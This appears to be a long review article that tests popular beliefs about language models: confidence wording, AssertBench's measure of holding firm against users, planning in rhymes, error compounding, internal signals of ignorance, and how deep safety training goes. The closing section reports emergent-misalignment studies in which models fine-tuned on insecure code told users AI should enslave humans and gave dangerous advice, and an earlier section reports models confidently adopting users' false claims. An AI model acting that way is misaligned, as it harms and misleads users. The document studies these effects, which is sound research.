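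The older models that Zhou and colleagues tested used emphatic wording much more often, because most of the prompts invited them to express certainty. On multiple-choice questions where guessing would be right 25% of the time, the models' emphatic answers were right 53% of the time and their hedged answers 32% of the time.

These percentages can be converted into the same form as the 34% claim. About 20% of all answers were emphatic, as were 17% of the wrong answers. If 53% of the emphatic answers were right, then about 24% of the right answers must have been emphatic. On this calculation, emphasis was about 40% more common in right answers than in wrong ones, nearly the reverse of the popular claim. The calculation pools nine models, so part of the difference could arise because the more accurate models were also more emphatic.

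Emphatic answers that are wrong almost half the time still deserve far more suspicion than the participants in Zhou and colleagues' reliance experiment showed.

### Being wrong is not the same as being unsure

One experiment seems to support the popular belief more directly. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) tested whether models stick to their judgment when a user contradicts them. It presented 2,000 true statements from a fact-checking dataset to seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Each statement appeared in three versions, in which the user said "I know that this statement is factually correct", said that it was incorrect, or claimed not to know. Each time, the model gave a verdict and a confidence score from 0 to 100.

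The main measure is the assertion rate, the share of statements on which the model gave the same verdict whether the user called the statement correct or incorrect. A model that always agrees with the user scores zero. Lee and Chowdhary calculated the rate separately for statements the model had judged correctly in the neutral version ("knows") and statements it had wrongly called false ("doesn't know").

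Six of the seven models had a higher assertion rate on the statements they "didn't know". Lee and Chowdhary suggest that models without a confident grasp of a fact compensate by taking rigid positions. They compare this informally to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people with little skill tend to overrate themselves.

But in six of the seven models, average confidence in the neutral version was higher for statements on which the model later held firm than for those on which it gave way. The difference was small for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (81% against 78%) and large for o3-mini (89% against 71%). Five models held firm more often both on statements they had misjudged and on statements they were surer about, which Lee and Chowdhary call a paradox.

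The paradox depends on the label "doesn't know", which records whether the model's verdict was wrong without measuring how sure the model was. A model that calls a true statement false may be quite certain that it is false, in which case it has a mistaken belief rather than a gap in its knowledge. A model that has no idea can still guess that the statement is true and be counted as knowing it.

Because every statement in the test was true, a model counted as "knowing" the statements it called true and "not knowing" the ones it called false. This alone could produce the result. Suppose that, of 1,000 true statements, a model is sure that 500 are true, wrongly sure that 100 are false, and unsure about 400. Suppose also that whenever it is unsure, it calls the statement true and agrees with the user.

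| Group | Statements | Of which unsure | Assertion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knows" | 900 | 400 | 56% |
| "Doesn't know" | 100 | 0 | 100% |

This imaginary model holds firm exactly when it is sure, yet its assertion rate is far higher for what it "doesn't know". Both patterns that Lee and Chowdhary found can therefore occur without any paradox or compensation.

If a model called statements false when unsure, the first pattern would reverse. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model with a higher assertion rate on statements it "knew", may be such a model. Its accuracy rose when the user took a position, even when the user called a true statement incorrect. This suggests that it had rejected many true statements in the neutral version without being sure they were false.

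Another weakness of the assertion rate is that it compares the model's verdicts in the two versions where the user takes a position, without checking whether they match its verdict in the neutral version. A model that wrongly calls a statement false in the neutral version, then corrects itself and calls it true in both others, counts as holding firm on something it "doesn't know".

GPT-4o-mini fits Lee and Chowdhary's reading best. It held firm more often on statements it had misjudged, and it had been less confident about the statements where it held firm (71%) than about those where it gave way (76%). A fairer test of all seven models would sort statements by confidence instead of correctness and include the false statements in the same dataset.

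*AssertBench* still shows that pressure from users can distort confidence. In all seven models, calibration was worst when the user wrongly called a true statement incorrect. o3-mini's accuracy fell by nearly 30% in that condition. A model that a user pushes into an error can therefore state the error confidently, which has more to do with agreeing with the user than with not knowing the answer.

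The probabilities that models assign to their answers also show that error differs from uncertainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) examines cases where a model has the correct knowledge but still gives a wrong answer, for instance after a change in the prompt. The researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer and by how much the meaning varied across repeated samples. In Llama and Gemma models, a substantial share of these errors came with high certainty, while many correct answers came with less, so no certainty threshold would have cleanly separated the two. A model may therefore sound sure of a wrong answer because it is certain by these measures.

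### Does wording follow internal uncertainty?

A model that confidently gives a wrong answer may have assigned that answer a high probability, or it may have been uncertain without showing it in its wording. Comparing wording with correctness cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers also compare wording with signs of uncertainty inside the model.

Sadi and colleagues cite Yona and colleagues (2024) and Ji and colleagues (2025) for the finding that how sure a model sounds agrees only moderately with how sure it is internally. This contradicts both the idea that wording is unrelated to uncertainty and the idea that a model gets more emphatic as its uncertainty grows. A model could still often sound sure when its internal state is uncertain.

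Models seem to express confidence rather differently in numbers than in words. Michael and colleagues compared the confidence that GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models stated as a percentage with the models' token probabilities, and the stated confidence tended to be lower. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the models usually reasoned in writing first, which raises the probability of the final token.

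One possible reason models don't express their doubts is that reward models penalize hedging. Fein and colleagues removed most of this penalty by correcting the reward models' internal activity, so those models' treatment of hedges was at least partly separable from their judgment of the answer. A similar intervention on an assistant could show whether its wording is separable too. If researchers could make it hedge more or less without changing its answers, its assertiveness would be partly a matter of style. To make the wording a better guide to the model's uncertainty, though, the intervention would have to add hedges mainly where the model is uncertain, since hedging everything equally would be no more informative than hedging nothing.

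### Verdict: it fails as a general rule

The claim that models sound surer when they know less describes a pattern, not a cause, so measuring released models is enough to test it. Five recent open models hedged more often in wrong answers than in right ones, and more often when the question lacked a crucial detail. Stated confidence fell as LifeEval got harder. The exceptions were three models on a task designed to mislead them. The 34% figure doesn't come from any known study.

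The claim that models are overconfident on average holds for hard questions, but they are often underconfident on easy ones. The claim that wording carries no information is slightly too strong, because hedging is a reason to check an answer, even though a lack of hedging is a poor reason to trust one.

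## Is there anything inside beyond predicting the next word?

People who call a language model "just autocomplete" usually infer that, because it only predicts the next word, it can't look ahead, its mistakes must pile up as its answer gets longer, and nothing inside it tracks whether it knows the answer. The last claim would explain why an answer's wording is such a weak guide to its correctness, since the model would have no basis for sounding less sure when it doesn't know.

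Experts hold such beliefs too. In lecture slides, Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote that language models have no common sense or memory and "can't plan their answer".

### What the training objective leaves open

Pretraining scores a model on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The score doesn't depend on how the model arrived at that probability, so training can favour any computation that makes the prediction more accurate. For some tokens, it helps to represent a later word. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word is "a" or "an", depending on the noun that follows. A model that always writes "a" will usually be right, but one that already represents "accountant" can do better.

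In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used sentences like this to test Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. The researchers then looked inside the models for features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something fairly specific, such as a word or a topic. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made the model worse at choosing "an". In cases where a model had failed, multiplying the features' activity by five sharply improved its choices, but boosting random features had no such benefit.

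The researchers found similar features in sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there is 1", where the choice between "is" and "are" depends on a number the model has to work out. This is evidence against the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit and so isn't looking ahead.

A plan formed at one token can affect a word much later, because a mechanism called attention lets the model use its internal activity from all the earlier tokens. Training can reinforce this, since an error on the later word also adjusts the weights that produced the earlier activity. Another argument against planning is that a model has nowhere to keep a plan, and the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* describes any concepts or strategies in a model as "cleared at each step". The model does apply the same function again for every token, but that function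 also uses the earlier activity.

Pretraining may still put little pressure on a model to plan, because the model always continues from the real text. If it fails to predict "an", the text supplies "an" anyway, and the noun becomes easy to guess. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model continues from its own words, may create more pressure to plan, but they did not test this.

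### How Anthropic traced a rhyme

The best-known evidence of planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have improvised, writing most of the line before looking for a rhyme to end it, or it could have picked "rabbit" first and written a line to fit.

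To find out, the researchers needed a readable version of the model's internal activity. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so they trained a replacement that imitates part of the network using 30 million more readable features. They worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to see which features had contributed to it. The resulting diagram describes the replacement and is only a hypothesis about Claude, so they tested it by changing the features' activity in Claude itself.

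The researchers found that features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model began the second line. They had expected it to improvise. The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons.

Three interventions supported this account:

- When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line that led naturally to "habit" instead.
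- When they suppressed both words and injected a feature for "green", the last word changed only if they did so at the line break. The same change at any other token had no effect.
- In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about the moon's "gentle light", for example, it wrote a line ending in "verdant green", giving up the rhyme.

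The 70% measures how often an injected plan took effect, not how often Claude makes plans of its own. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either their method missed the plan or there was none. It is also unclear how strictly they counted successes, since one of the printed examples of "rabbit" injections ends in "hare".

Across all the behaviours Lindsey and colleagues studied, the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They present their cases as existence proofs and call them a biased sample. One existence proof is enough to contradict the claim that models never look ahead, if it holds up. But Claude and the replacement network are both private, so outside researchers have had to look for the same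 behaviour in other models.

### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) developed a simpler test and applied it to 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal activity at the end of many first lines with one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and took the difference. They then scaled the difference up slightly and added it to the model's activity at one token near the end of a new first line. After a line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B normally continued "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the change, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In all but the models that were worst at rhyming, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the normal rhyme did without the change.

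They also checked whether the earlier words in the line had adapted to the intended rhyme. They deleted the first line and the final word, then asked the model to complete the remaining text. It still produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, and did about as well on lines where the intervention had set the rhyme. The subject of the first line can't explain the second result, because the intervention changed only the rhyme.

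Maar and colleagues probably go too far in concluding that this kind of planning is universal in language models. Changing the activity at the last word of the first line affected every model they tested, but changing it at the line break had a strong effect only on Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. A change at the last word, such as "wing", alters the model's record of the sound it has to match. That would also change the rhyme of a model that didn't plan ahead and used the record only near the end of its line.

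In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) separated these possibilities. They first trained probes to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, the probes did clearly better at the line break than at the first token of the new line. Then they replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma 3 27B switched to the new rhyme in 63% of its lines. The margin of error is wide, from 48% to 78%, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B almost never switched and continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

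A probe could read the rhyme at the line break in all three models, but only one of them used it there. In the other two, the information may have been there only because attention copied it from the neighbouring word, with nothing later depending on the copy. Hanna and Ameisen give a simpler example of why a probe that can read a future word doesn't prove the model planned it. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its output far in advance, although continuing the sequence takes no planning.

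They therefore require that a plan's internal representation both cause the later word and shape the words in between so that the later word fits. In rhyming couplets, the Qwen3 models they tested mostly met only the first requirement. When the researchers changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models adopted the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, but the new lines led up to that rhyme no better than the original lines did. Typically, the model wrote most of the line without much planning, then near the end looked back for the sound it had to match. Only a minority of cases involved features for a particular word, such as "night" before the phrase "in the night".

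This result is less favourable than what Maar and colleagues report for the same model family, possibly because the tests differed. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for the last word, whereas Hanna and Ameisen compared the old and new lines while still pushing the model towards the new rhyme. A strong enough push could produce the rhyme after almost any line, hiding the effect of a small adaptation in the wording.

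Very small models show even less sign of planning. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to extend Anthropic's result to four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Injecting a word at the line break usually made it the first word of the next line and did not change the rhyme. Even replacing all the activity at the line break with activity from a nearly identical poem changed the rhyme in only 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. Jacopin regards this as a limit on how far Anthropic's finding extends, not a refutation, partly because the tools were much coarser than Anthropic's.

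Nearly all this research concerns rhymes and short grammatical choices, because these are the cases that current tools can isolate. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) describes a search for planning in small models across other subjects, including code and cooking. Only rhyme had suitable features, though models may plan elsewhere in ways the tools cannot isolate. On ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes quickly became less accurate as they predicted further ahead, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

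Interventions on Claude, Gemma and Qwen models contradict the belief that a model never looks ahead. The evidence also does not support the opposite belief, that a model works out its whole answer before it starts to write.

### Must errors compound?

LeCun's slides also contain a mathematical argument that models which write one token at a time "are doomed". Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If this probability is the same for every token and the errors are independent, then the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

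P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 1,000-token answer has about a 0.004% chance of containing no errors. LeCun repeated the argument in a seminar at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
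| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The algebra is correct, so the dispute is about whether the formula describes real models. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and a model can't recover from them. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

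In at least one well-studied case, an early mistake made later ones more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models often got the last digit of a result wrong when they wrote out the whole number, but became more accurate and more confident when the researchers supplied the correct earlier digits.

For a given average error rate, this can make flawless long answers more common. Suppose a model writes answers of 1,000 tokens. In one answer out of ten, it goes off course and then gets 100 tokens wrong, and its other answers contain no errors. Its average error rate is 1% per token, so the formula predicts that 0.004% of its answers will be flawless. The true figure is 90%, because the errors are concentrated in a few answers.

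Once an answer has gone wrong, though, the outlook can be worse than the formula suggests. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches how this could work. If each step fails with probability q when everything before it is correct, and earlier errors add to the risk in proportion to a number c, the average failure rate at step t is roughly

q × (1 + c)^(t − 1)

If c were 2%, the hundredth step would fail about seven times as often as the first. The paper presents this only as a rough illustration and does not estimate c from data.

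Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, question the constant error rate. Most tokens, they argue, are easy to predict from nearby text, and only a few "key" tokens, such as factual claims and logical steps, carry much risk. They replace the formula with

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where k is the number of key tokens and e_non, the error rate for the others, is close to zero. They cite an estimate that about 9% of tokens are key. If those fail 1% of the time and the others never do, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 40% chance of being correct.

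That improves the odds, but they still decline exponentially as the answer gets longer. If 9% of tokens are key at every length, a 10,000-token answer has 900 key tokens and a 0.012% chance of being correct. To avoid this, Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that key tokens make up a smaller share of longer texts. If the number of key tokens grew with the square root of the length, the chance would be about 6%. But they also describe the share as "small and stable", which suggests that it doesn't shrink, and they did not measure how the number grows or fit their formula to any model's results.

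The assumption that errors are permanent matters most, and some recent theory still relies on it. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) states that a model can't undo an early error by itself. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses a measure of distance from a reference answer in which later tokens can never undo an earlier mistake. The assumption suits a task where the answer is one number and every digit counts, but it suits written reasoning much less well. There, a model can write a wrong intermediate result and correct it a few lines later, so the final answer can still be right even though the wrong tokens remain in the text.

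Miranda proposes a simple alternative in which a model moves between being on track and off track. Suppose it goes off track with probability 1% at each token and, once off track, has a 10% chance per token of getting back. After a long text, the chance that it is on track settles at

0.10 / (0.01 + 0.10) ≈ 91%

and adding more tokens no longer lowers it. If recovery were impossible, the chance after 1,000 tokens would again be 0.004%. Miranda proposes comparing the two models with the results of AI systems that can check their work, for example with a program that verifies proofs, but reports no results.

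### What long tasks show

Long tasks offer a practical test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that the horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's largely software-based tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

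These models still write one token at a time. If one writes 200,000 tokens during a 27-hour task, then under LeCun's formula it can succeed half the time only if it averages no more than one fatal error per 290,000 tokens or so. Either such models almost never make mistakes, or they repair most of them. Repair is easier on software tasks, where an agent can run its code, read the error message and try again.

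However, a model's success rate could still fall exponentially with task length even if its time horizon is long. If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of work, and it completes 27-hour tasks half the time, it should complete 9-hour tasks 79% of the time and 54-hour tasks 25% of the time. To test the formula, we have to compare these figures with the model's actual success rates at different lengths. A rising time horizon shows that the failure rate can keep falling even though models still write one token at a time.

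The belief that errors must compound until long answers become hopeless is therefore wrong, although an early error can make later ones more likely, as it did in arithmetic. The time horizons alone do not establish how quickly success declines with length in today's models.

### Does a model register what it doesn't know?

Researchers have studied internal signals of ignorance in language models for several years. Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found some features that respond to people and things familiar to a model, and others that respond to unfamiliar ones. Changing these features affected whether the model treated a question about someone as one it could answer. Lindsey and colleagues then traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku uses similar features.

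Researchers asked a model which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it did not recognise. When they gave it a plain sentence to complete, outside the usual chat format, it wrote "Pickleball". In a chat, it replied that it could find no record of him. A guess makes sense for text prediction, because a sentence that begins "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" will probably end with a sport. The model learned to decline to guess in post-training.

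In a chat, the model declines to answer by default, because the chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features. An unfamiliar name strengthens them. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group and let the model reply "Basketball".

Interventions mostly confirmed this. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes answered with a word such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it decline the question about Jordan, and many of the interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

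The mechanism can also misfire. When asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, even though the model could not name one of his papers. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer the Karpathy question too.

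So the signal seems to track whether a name is familiar, not whether the model can recall the fact in question. Lindsey and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects any deeper awareness of the model's own knowledge. Familiarity and recall usually go together, but with an obscure question about a famous person, the default can switch off even though the model can't recall the answer.

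The interventions on Claude show that the model itself uses a signal to decide whether to answer. The add-ons that Nakkiran and colleagues trained and the probe that Che and colleagues used read related signals from other models, but neither result shows that those models use the signals this way.

### Surprised by invented history

If models learn to decline during post-training, a model without post-training might have the signal but never express it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, looked for this in models trained without RLHF. They trained a small model from scratch on Classical Chinese and also tested seven older English and Japanese models.

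The researchers gave the models descriptions of real events, invented events, and real events with one invented action. In one of the mixed examples, the poet Su Shi passes an imperial examination, as he did in 1057, and then presents the art of flying. The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probabilities to the tokens in a text. A perplexity of 30 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely tokens.

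| Model | Real events | Invented events | Real events with an invented action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical Chinese, 318 million parameters | 31.3 | 74.7 | 132.8 |
| GPT-2 XL (English), 1.56 billion | 10.2 | 25.7 | 39.5 |
| rinna 1B (Japanese), 1.3 billion | 38.9 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| rinna Small (Japanese), 110 million | 251.8 | 138.3 | 136.5 |

Six of the eight models predicted text about invented history less well than text about real history; the exceptions were the two smallest Japanese models. But this did not lead any of the eight to express more doubt. The Classical Chinese model used phrases such as "I do not know" more often in answering familiar questions (8.3% of responses) than questions outside its training material (3.5%). It probably learned such phrases as a matter of style, because officials in the old texts often say "this foolish minister does not know" before giving a detailed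 answer. The difference between the two rates is uncertain because it comes from seven snapshots of a single training run.

Chen and colleagues take the perplexity gap as evidence that the models encode historical facts. But like the features in Claude, the gap may reflect how familiar the wording is more than whether the event happened. No complete description of a real event appeared more than once in the training texts, but parts of these descriptions did. A phrase about the general Huo Qubing marching from Longxi appeared 40 times, while a phrase from an invented event, about a campaign against the Arab Empire, never appeared. The phrase "the art of flying" would also be surprising in almost any context.

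Perplexity is a different kind of evidence from a feature or a probe. It is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to text that someone else wrote, so it shows that the model's predictions distinguish the two kinds of history, but not where that information is located in the model or whether it could affect an answer. The results also do not establish Chen and colleagues' claim that models need RLHF to express doubt, because the researchers did not train any of the models to express it. They themselves cite earlier work that used fine-tuning to teach GPT-3 to state calibrated confidence.

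Claude 3.5 Haiku has an internal signal for when it lacks knowledge, and changing that signal changes whether the model answers. This contradicts the belief that models have no such signal. The signal is a poor safeguard when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact, and a model trained only to predict text may never express the signal in its output.

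## Is safety training a thin layer over an unchanged model?

Claude 3.5 Haiku learned in post-training not to guess about unfamiliar names, but it still guessed outside the chat format. Examples like this make safety training look superficial. One version of this belief is that post-training teaches a model only style, and the other is that the assistant is a mask over something that training left unchanged.

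### Where the two versions come from

The style version goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which named it the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that "alignment" teaches it which format to use with people. "Alignment" here means all the training that turns a base model into an assistant, not just safety training.

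To test the idea, the researchers fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 examples, mostly from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, without reinforcement learning. On 300 new prompts, people rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. Just 13 of the training examples involved toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, including six of the ten that had malicious intent.

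If post-training mostly teaches style, as the hypothesis claims, a small set of examples should be enough. The forum post *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false* argues that the hypothesis fails if this prediction fails, and objects that the LIMA paper contains no benchmark tests.

The mask version is best known from a cartoon that began to circulate around the end of 2022. It shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a smiley-face mask that stands for RLHF. Taken literally, the cartoon implies that safety training leaves the rest of the model unchanged, and that removing it would expose something alien. Lin describes a milder misconception, in which a removable filter covers a neutral core.

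### How many tokens change

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) provided the best-known evidence for the style version in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a chat model answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave its base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat model had chosen. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The rest were often words that structure an answer, such as "However", or that belong to refusals and warnings, such as "cannot" and "sorry". Facts mostly appeared where the two models agreed.

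The researchers also made base models act as assistants without further training, using a prompt with a few instructions and three examples. On their tests, strong base models with this prompt matched or beat some released chat models. *Nudging* (2024) repeated the token comparison on larger models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B, and found that base and chat models' predictions differed more often where the base model's prediction was uncertain.

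The share of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much behaviour has changed, because the base model is given the start of the chat model's answer. If the chat model responds to a harmful request with "I'm sorry, but I cannot", the base model will probably continue the refusal and predict almost all the same later tokens, even though it might never have started a refusal itself. A change to one or two tokens can therefore decide whether the user gets the harmful answer.

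*Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, measured how much the rare changes matter. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5 32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning with checked answers. The next-token probabilities had hardly changed at more than 98% of positions in one version and 83% in the other. The team then had one model write solutions to the 2024 AIME problems, but replaced its token with the other model's choice at some of the places where the two differed most.

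| Training recipe | Model writing the solution | Tokens from the other model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 3.9% | 8.2% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 5.0% | 25.5% | below 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 7.8% | 8.2% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 10.1% | 44.8% | below 8.5% |

A few tokens in every hundred therefore accounted for the whole gain from training. The results still lend some support to the style version, because even where the probabilities had changed most, the trained model's new first choice was usually among the base model's top three. Training had mostly improved the model's choice among continuations it already ranked highly. *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that goes further. Tokens to which the base model had given a probability below 0.1% became the trained model's first choice over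 ten times as often as they did under the comparison methods.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) likewise found that 5% of tokens accounted for half of the change from reinforcement learning, mostly where the base model's predictions had been uncertain. All three studies of reinforcement learning looked at reasoning tasks, not safety training. The Qwen team also found that supervised fine-tuning changed far more token positions than reinforcement learning did. But supervised fine-tuning harmed calibration least in earlier comparisons, so changing more tokens does not necessarily do more damage.

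### Style or skill?

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tested LIMA's prediction on tasks with checkable answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and other copies on 1,000 examples of a specific task.

| Test | Accuracy with LIMA examples | Accuracy with task examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 14.7% | 46.5% |
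| SubQA (questions that need several steps) | 21% | 36% |

GPT-4o rated the LIMA model's mathematics answers above the other model's 84.4% of the time, although most of the LIMA model's answers were wrong. The LIMA paper's evaluation also relied on comparing answers, so it could have missed a lack of skill.

Raghavendra and colleagues then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes by type. Formatting errors almost stopped falling after 100 training examples, while reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set (7,500 examples for mathematics). The researchers also found that post-training made a model better at learning and using facts newer than its pretraining data.

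A defender of the hypothesis could reply that the base model already had the skill and the extra examples only made it easier to use. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, turn this reply into something measurable. They ask how much information one has to add to a model to reach a given score:

C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

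The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights. No one can compute the minimum program length, so the researchers searched for short programs, each of which sets an upper limit on that minimum. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the base model Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. Without such a program, none of the three base models they tested scored above 29.6%.

The highest scores required much larger programs. A small model, SmolLM3, kept improving on GSM8K until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, programs of about a kilobyte could get close to a model's best score, perhaps partly because the post-training data included the GSM8K training problems.

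By this definition, the hypothesis holds up well for mathematics, translation and following instructions. But the definition weakens the original claim, since a small addition can have large effects. The instruction "Answer every question with a lie" takes only 32 bytes and would change nearly everything a model writes. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) used a stricter definition, counting as superficial only what a model can do after changes to its output layer, but found that reasoning tasks needed more than that. Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that this cutoff is arbitrary and that changing only the output layer is not an efficient way to adapt a model. They did not test safety behaviour, and they write "adapted" instead of "aligned" to avoid confusion with safety research.

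### Narrow training with broad effects

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that some safety behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, has proved easy to remove from finished models. This shows that the training is fragile, but not whether an unchanged model lies underneath. The best evidence on that question comes from emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated ones. The effect surprised researchers in the field.

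*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments first reported in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers contained security flaws but didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave dangerous advice in response to harmless questions.

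On eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none before the training. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate was 6% on a set of 48 questions fixed in advance. The newer GPT-4.1 reached about 50%, while weaker models showed almost no effect.

Betley and colleagues compared these models with three controls:

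- Models trained in the same way on secure code did not become broadly misaligned.
- Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security.
- Models that no longer refused harmful requests did as users asked, but did not show the same broad misalignment.

The last control is a problem for the shoggoth image. If refusals had been hiding a hostile character, models without refusals should have revealed it. The insecure-code models, by contrast, mostly still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious answers to innocent ones.

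Another possible explanation is that the new training wears away the old safety training. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) says in its subtitle that narrow fine-tuning "erodes" safety alignment. But when Betley and colleagues trained a Qwen base model, which had no safety training to lose, insecure code made it misaligned too, while secure code did not. Erosion therefore can't be the whole explanation. It may still contribute, since the base model gave misaligned answers more often than its post-trained version. That comparison is rough, because the base model answered everything in code and the researchers had to put their questions inside a web application, where it is hard to tell a malicious answer from ordinary insecure code.

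### What changes inside the model

Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent a model attributes to the assistant matters. Someone who secretly puts security flaws into a stranger's code is probably malicious in other ways, whereas a teacher who writes the same code for a class is not. Later researchers found internal features that fit this idea. Training on insecure code strengthens one of them, which they call a "toxic persona", and it then becomes active on unrelated questions.

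Nadaf tested whether such a structure exists before the harmful training begins. Qwen2.5 14B, already trained as an assistant, processed the same answer twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The difference in the model's internal activity gave a set of directions for each of four unrelated subjects. These sets overlapped far more than random directions did (0.513 against 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1).

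Nadaf then removed the shared directions from the model's activity throughout training on bad advice. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and removing random directions had no such effect. Adding the shared directions to the original model, with no harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

Together, these interventions are good evidence that the directions can cause broad misalignment in this model. They are weaker evidence that the directions are necessary for it, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which left it nothing to generalise. They don't show whether pretraining or post-training created the directions. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the original contrast between datasets. Insecure code led to 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, and the educational version led to 4.5% to 8.0%.

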